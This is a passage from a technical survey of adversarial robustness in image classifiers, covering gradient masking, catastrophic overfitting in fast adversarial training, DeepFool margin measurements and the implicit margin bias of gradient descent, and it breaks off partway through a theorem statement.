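*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy for attacks that did not use the true label, so a leaked label cannot fully explain it. The paper also reports that after one-step training, a step along the gradient of the unaltered image could lower the loss at small perturbation budgets. When this happens, the attack helps the classifier even without a leaked label.

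### Gradient masking

Adversarial training that avoided the true label still left the ImageNet networks vulnerable to iterative attacks. After training on single steps towards the least likely class, Inception v3 had an accuracy of 73.9% against the same one-step attack at ε = 16, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Against the iterative version of the attack, accuracy was 1.5% after adversarial training and 0.7% without it. At ε = 2, the iterative attack left accuracy at 29.1% with adversarial training and 23.3% without it. So even after adversarial training, at most 29.1% of the images had an L-infinity margin above two brightness levels.

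Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. One-step training lowers the loss at the point the attack reaches. A flexible network can achieve this by making the loss low everywhere within the budget, which is robustness, or by making the loss so curved near the image that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless point while points of high loss remain nearby. They called the curved solution a degenerate minimum of the training problem. It is a case of gradient masking, in which a model resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients don't lead them to points of high loss.

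The adversarially trained Inception v3 network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* showed signs that training had weakened the one-step attack in general. The average cosine similarity between its one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3. Its average gradient norm was 0.17, against 0.10 for the ordinary network, so the loss had not simply become flat. One-step perturbations computed on it caused an error of 31.1% on Inception v4, while those computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2%.

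Two tests that need little computation exposed the masking. The adversarially trained network had an error of 22.0% on unaltered images and only 26.6% under the one-step attack at a budget of 16/256. Perturbations computed on Inception v4 raised the error to 36.3%. When Tramèr and colleagues gave the one-step attack a random start, as in R+FGSM, the error rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one along the network's own gradient.

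One remedy was to compute some of the training perturbations on other networks with fixed weights, because training cannot weaken an attack that does not depend on the weights being trained. For the larger Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the worst error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. White-box attacks with several steps or a random start succeeded about as often as before, so the method protected against attackers without access to the weights but gave little evidence of wider margins.

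### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM examples can gain real robustness and then lose it within one epoch, a single pass through the training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, studied it in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They measured how far the loss was from linear using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. Gradient alignment is one if the loss is linear in that region and near zero if the gradients are almost perpendicular.

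The collapse went as follows:

1. At the start of training, gradient alignment was about 0.85. The gradient was a good guide to the rest of the box, and FGSM found perturbations almost as harmful as those of PGD. Until the collapse, the average PGD loss never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%.
2. Lowering the loss at the FGSM points therefore lowered it across the box. By about epoch 23, accuracy on test images was 43.5% against FGSM and 40.1% against PGD.
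3. Within an epoch, the loss surface bent sharply around the images. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.
4. FGSM still followed the gradient at the image, but its full step now ended where the loss was low. FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7%. The training loss counted this as an improvement, so nothing in it pushed the weights back.
5. The loss remained high at other points in the box. PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it found them, and PGD accuracy fell to 0.0%.

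An image can withstand the full FGSM step even when its margin is much smaller than that step. Suppose that after a fraction u of the step, the true class leads its closest rival by 1 − 6u(1 − u). The lead starts at 1 and initially falls, so FGSM moves in this direction. It reaches −0.5 halfway along but returns to 1 by the end, so the attack fails. The label first changes at u ≈ 0.21, so the L-infinity margin is at most about a fifth of the budget. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this pattern in real networks. PGD tended to change each pixel by nearly the full budget on a robust network, but made many intermediate-sized changes on a collapsed one.

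Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the collapse does not require a deep network by reproducing it in a network with a single layer of four small filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified pixel noise, so small changes to the image switched many ReLU units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In ResNet-18, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

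After they collapsed, the networks were much less linear around their input images and much easier to attack. This fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robust networks are more linear.

### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues made a small change to FGSM training by starting each attack at a random point within the perturbation budget, taking one sign step of 1.25ε and clipping the result back to the budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this gave 46.06% accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, compared with 0.00% for plain FGSM training. With a step of 2ε, accuracy against PGD collapsed again. They also tried stopping plain FGSM training when PGD accuracy on one training batch suddenly dropped. This raised accuracy against PGD to 38.86% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.18% to 71.14%.

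Wong and colleagues concluded that random-start FGSM training was as effective as PGD training. For CIFAR-10, they based this on a comparison with the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different network and a weaker attack. When Wong and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD under their own accelerated schedule, they obtained 50.69%. Random-start FGSM training took 12.2 minutes, compared with 68.8 for PGD, but its robust accuracy was almost five points lower.

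Their evidence from MNIST is stronger because it does not depend on an attack. They trained small networks at ε = 0.3 and used mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to check every permitted change at ε = 0.1. The network trained using FGSM with a random start provably classified 96.8% of the digits correctly under all such changes, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. FGSM training with a random start can therefore produce wide input margins. The computation was too large to repeat at ε = 0.3 or on harder datasets.

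Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by varying the training examples. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network may become robust only to changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this variety was unnecessary. When they trained with PGD but moved every pixel of the final perturbation to plus or minus ε, robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

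They argued instead that the random start shortens the perturbation. For a step of size α that the attack clips to the budget, the mean squared change per pixel is

−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3.

With a random start and a step size of α = 1.25ε, the mean squared change per pixel is about 0.79ε². This is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.89ε, or roughly 7/255 when ε is 8/255. FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over a shorter distance. If the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well, and it did. With early stopping in every case, its robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255.

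With a shorter step, robust accuracy still collapses, but at a larger perturbation budget ε. In experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start networks had a robust accuracy of 0%.

### Penalising misaligned gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss. For each image x they drew a random change η within the budget and added a multiple of

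1 − cos(∇J(x, y), ∇J(x + η, y)).

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. It keeps the loss nearly linear within the box, so FGSM remains a strong attack throughout training. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, averaged over five training runs. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at the budget used in training.

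| Training method | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

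GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets but did not match ten-step PGD. It also made FGSM training about three times slower, because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient. At 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly more robust than GradAlign and needs only 1.5 times as many backward passes as FGSM. GradAlign was therefore useful mainly at larger budgets, where two-step PGD became unreliable. At 16/255, the robust accuracy of two-step PGD had a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not.

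The gap between GradAlign and PGD was larger on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 52.08% for ten-step PGD, 42.08% for GradAlign and 0.00% for random-start training, which had collapsed. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at any of the three perturbation budgets tried, up to 6/255. Random-start training did collapse at 6/255, where its robust accuracy was 0.1%, compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM. The ImageNet runs took too much compute to repeat with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance. The collapse still shows that a random start does not reliably prevent the problem.

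Other researchers looked for ways to get the same effect with less computation. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared logits instead of gradients at the two points, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then dropped the comparison and kept only the noise, adding it to the image. *SORA* (2026) lists further remedies, including stronger noise without the final clipping and step sizes that adapt during training.

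### Newer accounts of the collapse

Gradient alignment describes how the loss surface changes, but not why training suddenly changes it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the change to individual training images. The attack lowers the loss on some images instead of raising it. A few of these abnormal examples appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevented it with negligible extra computation.

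*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that records kept once per epoch give no consistent warning. In its experiment, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. It attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that the training loss does not reflect. The two findings are compatible, since an average over an epoch can easily hide a few abnormal images.

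*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a certain label whenever a trigger pattern appears. In this account, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation, which acts as the trigger. This is close to the 2016 explanation of label leaking, and it would explain why FGSM accuracy jumps to 86.7%, about as high as a collapsed network's accuracy on unaltered images. It need not conflict with the geometric account, because if a network responds to a perturbation only at full strength, its loss must curve between the unaltered image and the fully perturbed one.

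### AutoAttack and the comparison with PGD training

A PGD test can overstate robustness if the experimenter chooses an unsuitable step size, number of steps or loss. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to reduce this risk. It combines several attacks and has no parameters to tune. They used it to re-examine most of the recently published defences. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's summary, researchers had overestimated the robustness of defences they claimed improved on standard PGD training, except for defences that used additional unlabelled data. For many models, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy at 8/255 by two to three points. AutoAttack was an obvious choice for later comparisons because it tested every defence in the same way and could overturn published claims.

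Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack on their own networks. At 8/255 it reduced the accuracy of GradAlign from 47.58% to 44.54% and that of random-start training to 42.80%, so GradAlign was still more accurate, but by less. At 16/255 the drop for GradAlign was much larger, from 28.88% to 20.56%.

The ranking of training methods can depend on the attack used to test them. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with one derived from another norm, so that pixels with larger gradients change more. This step, combined with random noise and a penalty on changes in the logits, gave the highest accuracy against 50-step PGD (56.12%) in a CIFAR-10 benchmark. Against AutoAttack, the combination's accuracy was 49.62%, slightly below that of two other single-step methods, NuAT (50.10%) and LIET (49.99%). Training took 1.42 times as long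 as plain FGSM training.

These results are better than the 2020 AutoAttack figures, but they do not show that single-step training has caught up with PGD training, because training recipes have also changed. A fair comparison would require a PGD-trained network with the same architecture and recipe. In the 2020 comparisons that used a common recipe, PGD training with seven or ten steps outperformed single-step training on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 to 5 points at 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting also remains a risk. It occurred in one of three training runs that combined the ordinary FGSM step with the 2025 recipe's noise and penalty.

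## Measured distances from images to the decision boundary

Researchers have to estimate a distance for every image to track how margins change, and FGSM gives only a crude estimate. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack for this purpose that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label.

### How DeepFool estimates the distance

For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

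r = −(w·x + b) · w / ‖w‖₂².

DeepFool treats a deep network as linear near the current image, jumps to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats the procedure from the new point. With several classes, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score of every class at the current image, and the gradient of each score with respect to the pixels.
2. For each rival class, divide the originally predicted class's lead by the L2 norm of that lead's gradient. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that rival.
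3. Pick the rival with the smallest estimate and move the image straight to its linearised boundary.
4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1.
5. Once it has changed, add up all the moves to get the perturbation.

The moves often converge to a point on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across it.

For the L-infinity norm, step 2 divides by the L1 norm of the gradient, and step 3 moves every pixel by the estimated distance in the direction of the gradient's sign. Each move is a sign step toward a single rival class. In the earlier two-pixel example, where FGSM failed with a budget of 0.4, the true class's score exceeded rival A's by 2 − 4r_1 and rival B's by 3 + 5r_1 − 5r_2. DeepFool estimates the distances as 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/10 = 0.3, chooses B, and reaches the nearest boundary in one move.

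Like any successful attack, DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the margin. It overestimates the distance when the first gradients lead towards the wrong part of a curved boundary. Suppose the true class's lead after a change (r_1, r_2) is 1 − r_1 − 2r_2². At the original image, the gradient has no component along r_2, so DeepFool moves only along r_1 and reaches the boundary at an L2 distance of 1. The point (0.25, 0.61) is also on the boundary, at a distance of only 0.66. (DeepFool in this form also ignores the valid pixel range, so the nearest permitted adversarial example may be farther away than its result.)

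Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the 2013 L-BFGS search. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's L2 length.

| Network | Images | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
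| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | – | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | – | 4.7% |

The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage for two reasons. FGSM's sign step is the best linear step for the L-infinity norm, but the table measures L2 length. The researchers also used one ε for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, and this was far more than many images needed. L-BFGS is a better comparison because it also seeks a short L2 change for each image. DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than those from L-BFGS and took much less computation. On the MNIST LeNet, one image took 110 milliseconds with DeepFool and more than 4 seconds with L-BFGS. The similar lengths are encouraging, but both methods follow gradients and could miss the same nearby boundary.

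### Distances during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track how the distance from images to the decision boundary changes during training. They trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a dense network on MNIST, both with cross-entropy loss. After each epoch they measured the L2 and L-infinity distances for 1,000 randomly chosen training images and 1,000 test images. If DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until they found an adversarial example.

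Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped in the first epoch, fell steeply over the next few, and then kept falling more slowly. On Fashion-MNIST the fall continued through the 40 epochs shown, even when accuracy was barely changing. On MNIST the fall was small but visible. Training and test images had nearly the same average distances throughout, so poor generalisation from training to test images does not explain the small margins.

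Each of these distances is an upper bound, so the small values late in training are good evidence that the margins were small. The size of the fall is less certain, because DeepFool may have overestimated the distances more in early epochs than in later ones. Part of the apparent fall would then have come from the attack becoming more accurate. Mickisch and colleagues acknowledged the need to check DeepFool's estimates with other attacks or formal lower bounds.

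Adversarial training, which kept the same architectures and loss but replaced half the images in each batch with PGD examples, changed this pattern. The average distance still jumped in the first epoch, but on Fashion-MNIST it then fell only slightly, and the fall began later. On MNIST it rose instead, and the average L2 distance was nearly twice as large as after ordinary training. PGD limited the training perturbations in the L-infinity norm, so the gain carried over to the L2 norm.

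Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for why the distances fell under ordinary training and rejected both. The first was overfitting, which should raise test error, but test error was falling too. The second was that the network was too small to combine accuracy with wide margins, but it kept its margins under adversarial training. This evidence against the second explanation is convincing for MNIST, where the adversarially trained network also reached near-perfect accuracy. It is weaker for harder datasets, where adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Mickisch and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 networks behaved the same way under ordinary training but leave those results for a later version of the paper.

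These experiments show that the choice of training images affects the margins, because the researchers changed the images and kept the rest of the procedure the same. During ordinary training, distance fell as accuracy rose, but this is only a correlation. Many other properties of the network changed over the same epochs, including the size of its weights and the confidence of its predictions, so we cannot determine from the measurements alone whether the loss, the optimiser or the data moved the boundary. The measurements do conflict with a simple reading of the theory that training enlarges a margin.

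Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they moved closer still during training, with or without adversarial examples. For misclassified images, DeepFool measures the distance at which the wrong label changes, which is not an input margin. Mickisch and colleagues suggested that cross-entropy loss pushes the boundary towards these images to correct them. Once the boundary passes an image, that image is correctly classified, but its tiny margin lowers the average for correctly classified images. This cannot account for the whole fall in that average, since the distances of correctly classified images shrank more generally.

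### Margins in different directions

The average distance to the nearest boundary does not show what kind of change reaches it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured a separate L2 margin for each chosen group of directions by running DeepFool with the perturbation confined to that group.

The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions. The two classes differed along one direction, and the other 99 contained only random noise. After training on 10,000 points, a network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly. Its median margin along the useful direction was 2.5. When DeepFool could search only the other 99 directions, the median was 12.4. In a random three-dimensional subspace it was 27.9. The network's boundary lay across the direction that separated the classes,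 and its output was much less sensitive to changes in the other directions.

Nobody knows in advance which directions separate the classes in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from low frequencies (gradual changes in brightness) to high frequencies (fine detail). On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small in the low frequencies and large in the high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies, which suggests that the network used information from the whole spectrum.

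This pattern could have come from the architecture instead of the data, so the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern did not exactly mirror the old one. On CIFAR-10, where the margins had been nearly even, the swap had a less obvious effect.

In a second intervention, on CIFAR-10, the researchers kept only a 16 by 16 block of low-frequency components in each training image. A network trained on these filtered images had very large margins in the high frequencies and was only about three percentage points less accurate on the original test images. A few more epochs of training on filtered images had a similar effect on the margins of a network first trained on the originals. Before that extra training, this network classified only 27.45% of the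 filtered images correctly, because it had used fine detail that the filtering removed, and its boundary crossed those high-frequency directions.

The frequency experiments give causal evidence, which DeepFool's correlations over training epochs cannot. Changing which directions carried information about the class also changed which directions had small margins. A network must have some boundary across the directions it uses to tell the classes apart, but that does not explain why the boundary is so close in those directions.

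Another artificial dataset had two classes that could be separated in two ways. In one direction, the classes differed by a small amount, and a flat boundary could separate them. In a second direction, clusters of the two classes alternated at intervals of 10 units, so a boundary with several bends could pass about 5 units from each cluster. When the classes differed by very little in the first direction, the network used the alternating clusters. As the researchers increased this difference, the network switched abruptly to the flat boundary, although it was only about a unit or less from the data. Test accuracy was 100% either way up to the switch. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjectured that training tends to join points of the same class by straight paths where possible. The experiment doesn't prove this conjecture, but it clearly shows that training can produce a much smaller input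 margin than the data allow.

Adversarial training with L2 PGD raised the margins at all frequencies, especially high ones. This was surprising because the training perturbations on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that small changes to the training images can make a network stop using features in quite different directions. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network appeared not to use high-frequency features that the ordinary network had used. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83%, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network.

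Perturbing a few training images can also change the boundary near them. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with correctly labeled DeepFool examples, and trained it a little further. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the original adversarial directions, but changed far less near a set of 1,000 unmodified images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. Enlarging the margins of selected training images in selected directions may therefore have little effect on other images.

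### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

If most directions have large margins, testing a network with random noise will rarely find the directions with small ones. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved this for an image near a flat boundary in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. If the noise has a fixed L2 length, the probability that it pushes the image across the boundary falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary moves the image toward or away from it, and in high dimensions that part is usually tiny.

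They tested trained networks on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), and two pretrained networks on all thousand ImageNet classes. For each image, they first used a gradient-based attack to search for the smallest perturbation that made the network misclassify it. When the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes, up to ten times the size of the adversarial one. The noise columns in the table give the share of these test images that the network misclassified under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

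| Images and network | Vulnerable to the attack | Noise, 2 times as long | Noise, 5 times as long | Noise, 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, noise twice as long as the attack perturbation almost never fooled the network, even with 2,000 attempts per image. On ImageNet, where images have about 50 times as many pixel values, even noise ten times as long usually failed. A network can therefore pass an extensive noise test even though a known, much smaller change would fool it on nearly every image.

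Sutton and colleagues found that a small margin makes this possible. They also analysed a model in which the typical image gets ever closer to the boundary as the dimension grows. In that model, the probability that random noise causes an error does not shrink towards zero, because an image almost on the boundary needs only a slight push, which noise often provides. Once the margin is somewhat larger than the usual push from noise, noise no longer reveals the boundary, but an attacker can still cross it easily.

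Training on noisy images did not help much either, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already found on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, even large random perturbations during training left the networks about as vulnerable to attack and greatly reduced their accuracy.

The flat-boundary model cannot explain all the figures in the table. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, noise ten times as long as the margin should cross a flat boundary about once in 70 million attempts. With 2,000 attempts per image, the noise should cross the boundary for about 0.003% of the images, but it did so for 40.57%. The gradient attack may have overestimated the margins, in which case the noise was more than ten times as long as the true margin. Alternatively, the boundary may come close to the image in many directions, which would give random noise more chances to cross it.

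### Counting the directions that reach the boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many such directions there are. For each image, they searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 perturbations. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet.

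The search found all 50 directions for every image. The table compares the first and tenth directions for the two ResNet-50 networks. It gives the number of images, out of 100, whose label changed within each L2 distance (converted from the accuracies the paper reports).

| L2 distance | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
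|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images had at least ten perpendicular directions that reached the boundary within a distance of 0.25. Paiton and colleagues described the boundary as only marginally farther away across a large subspace than at its closest point. This slightly understates the difference, since the boundary was within 0.1 in the first direction for 46 images but in the tenth direction for only 12. The distance did, however, grow slowly after the first few directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther away in the tenth direction as well as the first.

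The researchers then sampled random combinations of these directions to see what lay between them, and searched along each combination for the boundary. The distances again increased smoothly as they added directions. This is strong evidence against the early suggestion that adversarial examples occupy tiny isolated pockets. However, the researchers counted a direction only if it reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range. In some cases only about 40% of the directions did so for the ordinary network, so the average leaves out many directions in which the boundary was probably farther away.

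A large subspace of nearby boundary points could also explain why long random noise sometimes succeeds. On average, a random change to a CIFAR-10 image has about 13% of its length within any given 50-dimensional subspace. If the change is ten times as long as the margin, the part inside the subspace is about 1.3 times the margin, which may be enough to reach the boundary. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested by measurement, because Sutton and colleagues studied different networks.

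On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, and the boundary often lay outside the valid pixel range. The number of nearby directions depends on the dataset. It also depends to some extent on the search, because each direction must be perpendicular to those already found, so a poor early choice affects all the later ones.

On CIFAR-10, distances differed much more between ordinary and adversarial training than between the two architectures, which gave similar distances when trained the same way. Paiton and colleagues had only one network for each combination of architecture and training method on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they trained five of each, and the results varied less between training runs than between images.

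## Gradient descent, margin maximisation and fragile networks

Mickisch and colleagues found that ordinary training moved the decision boundary closer to the images. This finding is puzzling because researchers have proved that gradient descent, the basic algorithm for training networks, increases a margin once the network classifies all its training images correctly. The proofs and the measurements concern different margins and very different lengths of training.

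The proofs describe an implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. A large network can classify its training images perfectly with many different boundaries, and for each of them the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the weights grow. The boundary that training reaches therefore depends on the steps the algorithm takes as well as on the loss.

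### Linear classifiers

When gradient descent trains a logistic regression model on linearly separable data, meaning data that some hyperplane divides without error, the weight vector grows without limit while its direction converges to that of a hard-margin SVM. This SVM maximises the smallest L2 margin on the training set. Soudry and colleagues proved this basic result in 2018, and *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) summarises it.

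The direction changes because of the shape of the loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is a sum of the training images, each multiplied by a coefficient. For an image with a large value of y·s (its label times its score), the coefficient is about exp(−y·s). As the weights grow, the images nearest the boundary dominate this sum and so determine the direction of later updates.

The updates also shrink. After t steps, the loss and the size of each update are both roughly proportional to 1/t, so the length of the weight vector grows like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or about ln t. Whatever early training added in other directions stays about the same size, so its share of the weight vector falls only as 1/ln t. Halving the remaining error in direction requires squaring the number of steps. For example, halving the error left after a thousand steps takes a million steps, and halving it again takes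 a trillion.

Even the classifier that gradient descent eventually approaches can be easy to fool. On Tanay and Griffin's partly noisy black-and-white images, it would be nearly the same as their hard-margin SVM, which is also easily fooled.

### Adversarial training reaches a large margin sooner

In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) studied how many steps a linear classifier needs to reach a given margin. Let γ be the largest L2 margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training data, and let α < γ be the L2 budget of the training attack. They proved that gradient descent on the attacked images reaches a margin of α in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − α), while gradient descent on the unaltered images may need a number exponential in 1/(γ − α). The difference can therefore grow rapidly as α approaches γ.

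The reason is the same as for FGSM training of logistic regression, with the L2 norm of the weights in place of the L1 norm. Scaling up the weights cannot lower the adversarial loss on an image closer than α to the boundary, so gradient descent has to move the boundary to lower it. On unaltered images, the loss can fall almost to zero as the weights grow, while the boundary hardly moves.

The polynomial guarantee depends on combining adversarial examples with gradient updates. Charles and colleagues also analysed a procedure that adds new adversarial examples each round, then picks any linear classifier that labels all the collected points correctly. With only two training points in d dimensions, the worst choices can keep the margin below a chosen value for a number of rounds exponential in d. This is because each round rules out only classifiers whose directions are close to earlier ones,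 and a high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many directions that are far apart.

### The optimiser and the norm

A classifier with the largest L2 margin can have a small L-infinity margin. For example, a training set might contain two 100-pixel images, one from each class. In one image, the first pixel has brightness 1 and the other 99 have brightness 0.6. In the other image, the first pixel has brightness 0 and the rest have brightness 0.4. The midpoint between the images is a uniform grey of 0.5. Each image differs from this grey by 0.5 in the first pixel and by 0.1 in every other pixel.

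The classifier with the largest L2 margin weights the pixels in proportion to these differences. Its boundary passes through the grey midpoint, at an L2 distance of 1.11 from each image, but its L-infinity margin is only 0.12. A classifier that uses only the first pixel has an L-infinity margin of 0.5, more than four times as large, although its L2 margin is less than half as large.

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that the optimiser determines which of these classifiers training approaches. They built on a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about steepest descent, a family of algorithms with one member for each norm. Each member changes the weights in the direction that lowers the linearised loss fastest for a step of a given size in its norm. On linearly separable data with an exponential loss, it converges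 to the classifier that maximises the smallest y·s over the training images, relative to the size of the weights in that norm. An image's distance from the decision boundary in a given norm is the absolute value of its score divided by the dual norm of the weights, so this classifier has the largest possible margin in the dual of the optimiser's norm.

Ordinary gradient descent is steepest descent for the L2 norm, which is its own dual, so it maximises the L2 margin. Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount. It is steepest descent for the L-infinity norm and maximises the L1 margin. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. It is steepest descent for the L1 norm and maximises the L-infinity margin. The table gives the margins each method reaches on the two images above, starting from zero weights and ignoring the limits on pixel values.

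| Optimiser | L1 margin | L2 margin | L-infinity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.48 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Sign gradient descent | 10.4 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| Coordinate descent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sign gradient descent applies the FGSM step to the weights, yet it gives the smallest margin of the three optimisers against FGSM. Faghri and colleagues confirmed the pattern on random separable data with more dimensions than examples. The differences between optimisers grew as the ratio of dimensions to examples increased.

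Even among linear models, the margin that gradient descent maximises also depends on how the model is parameterised. A two-layer convolutional network without nonlinear units computes a linear function of the image, but gradient descent on its two layers converges to a different classifier from gradient descent on a single weight vector. Faghri and colleagues proved that the convolutional network's classifier is as robust as possible to perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient (the strength of the strongest wave pattern in the perturbation) is limited.

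### The normalised margin

For deep networks, Lyu and Li studied a margin that involves no pixel distance at all. Take a ReLU network with D layers and no bias terms. Multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c^D, which leaves the boundary where it was. Networks with this property are called homogeneous. Because the logit margin grows with the weights, it is useful for comparing two networks only after allowing for the size of their weights. If θ is the list of all the weights, the normalised margin is

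(smallest logit margin on the training set) / ‖θ‖₂^D.

Lyu and Li's theorem assumes a homogeneous network and a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. It also assumes that at some point the total training loss falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training image correctly. For cross-entropy, a total below ln 2 is enough. From then on:

1. The training loss approaches zero and the weights grow without limit.
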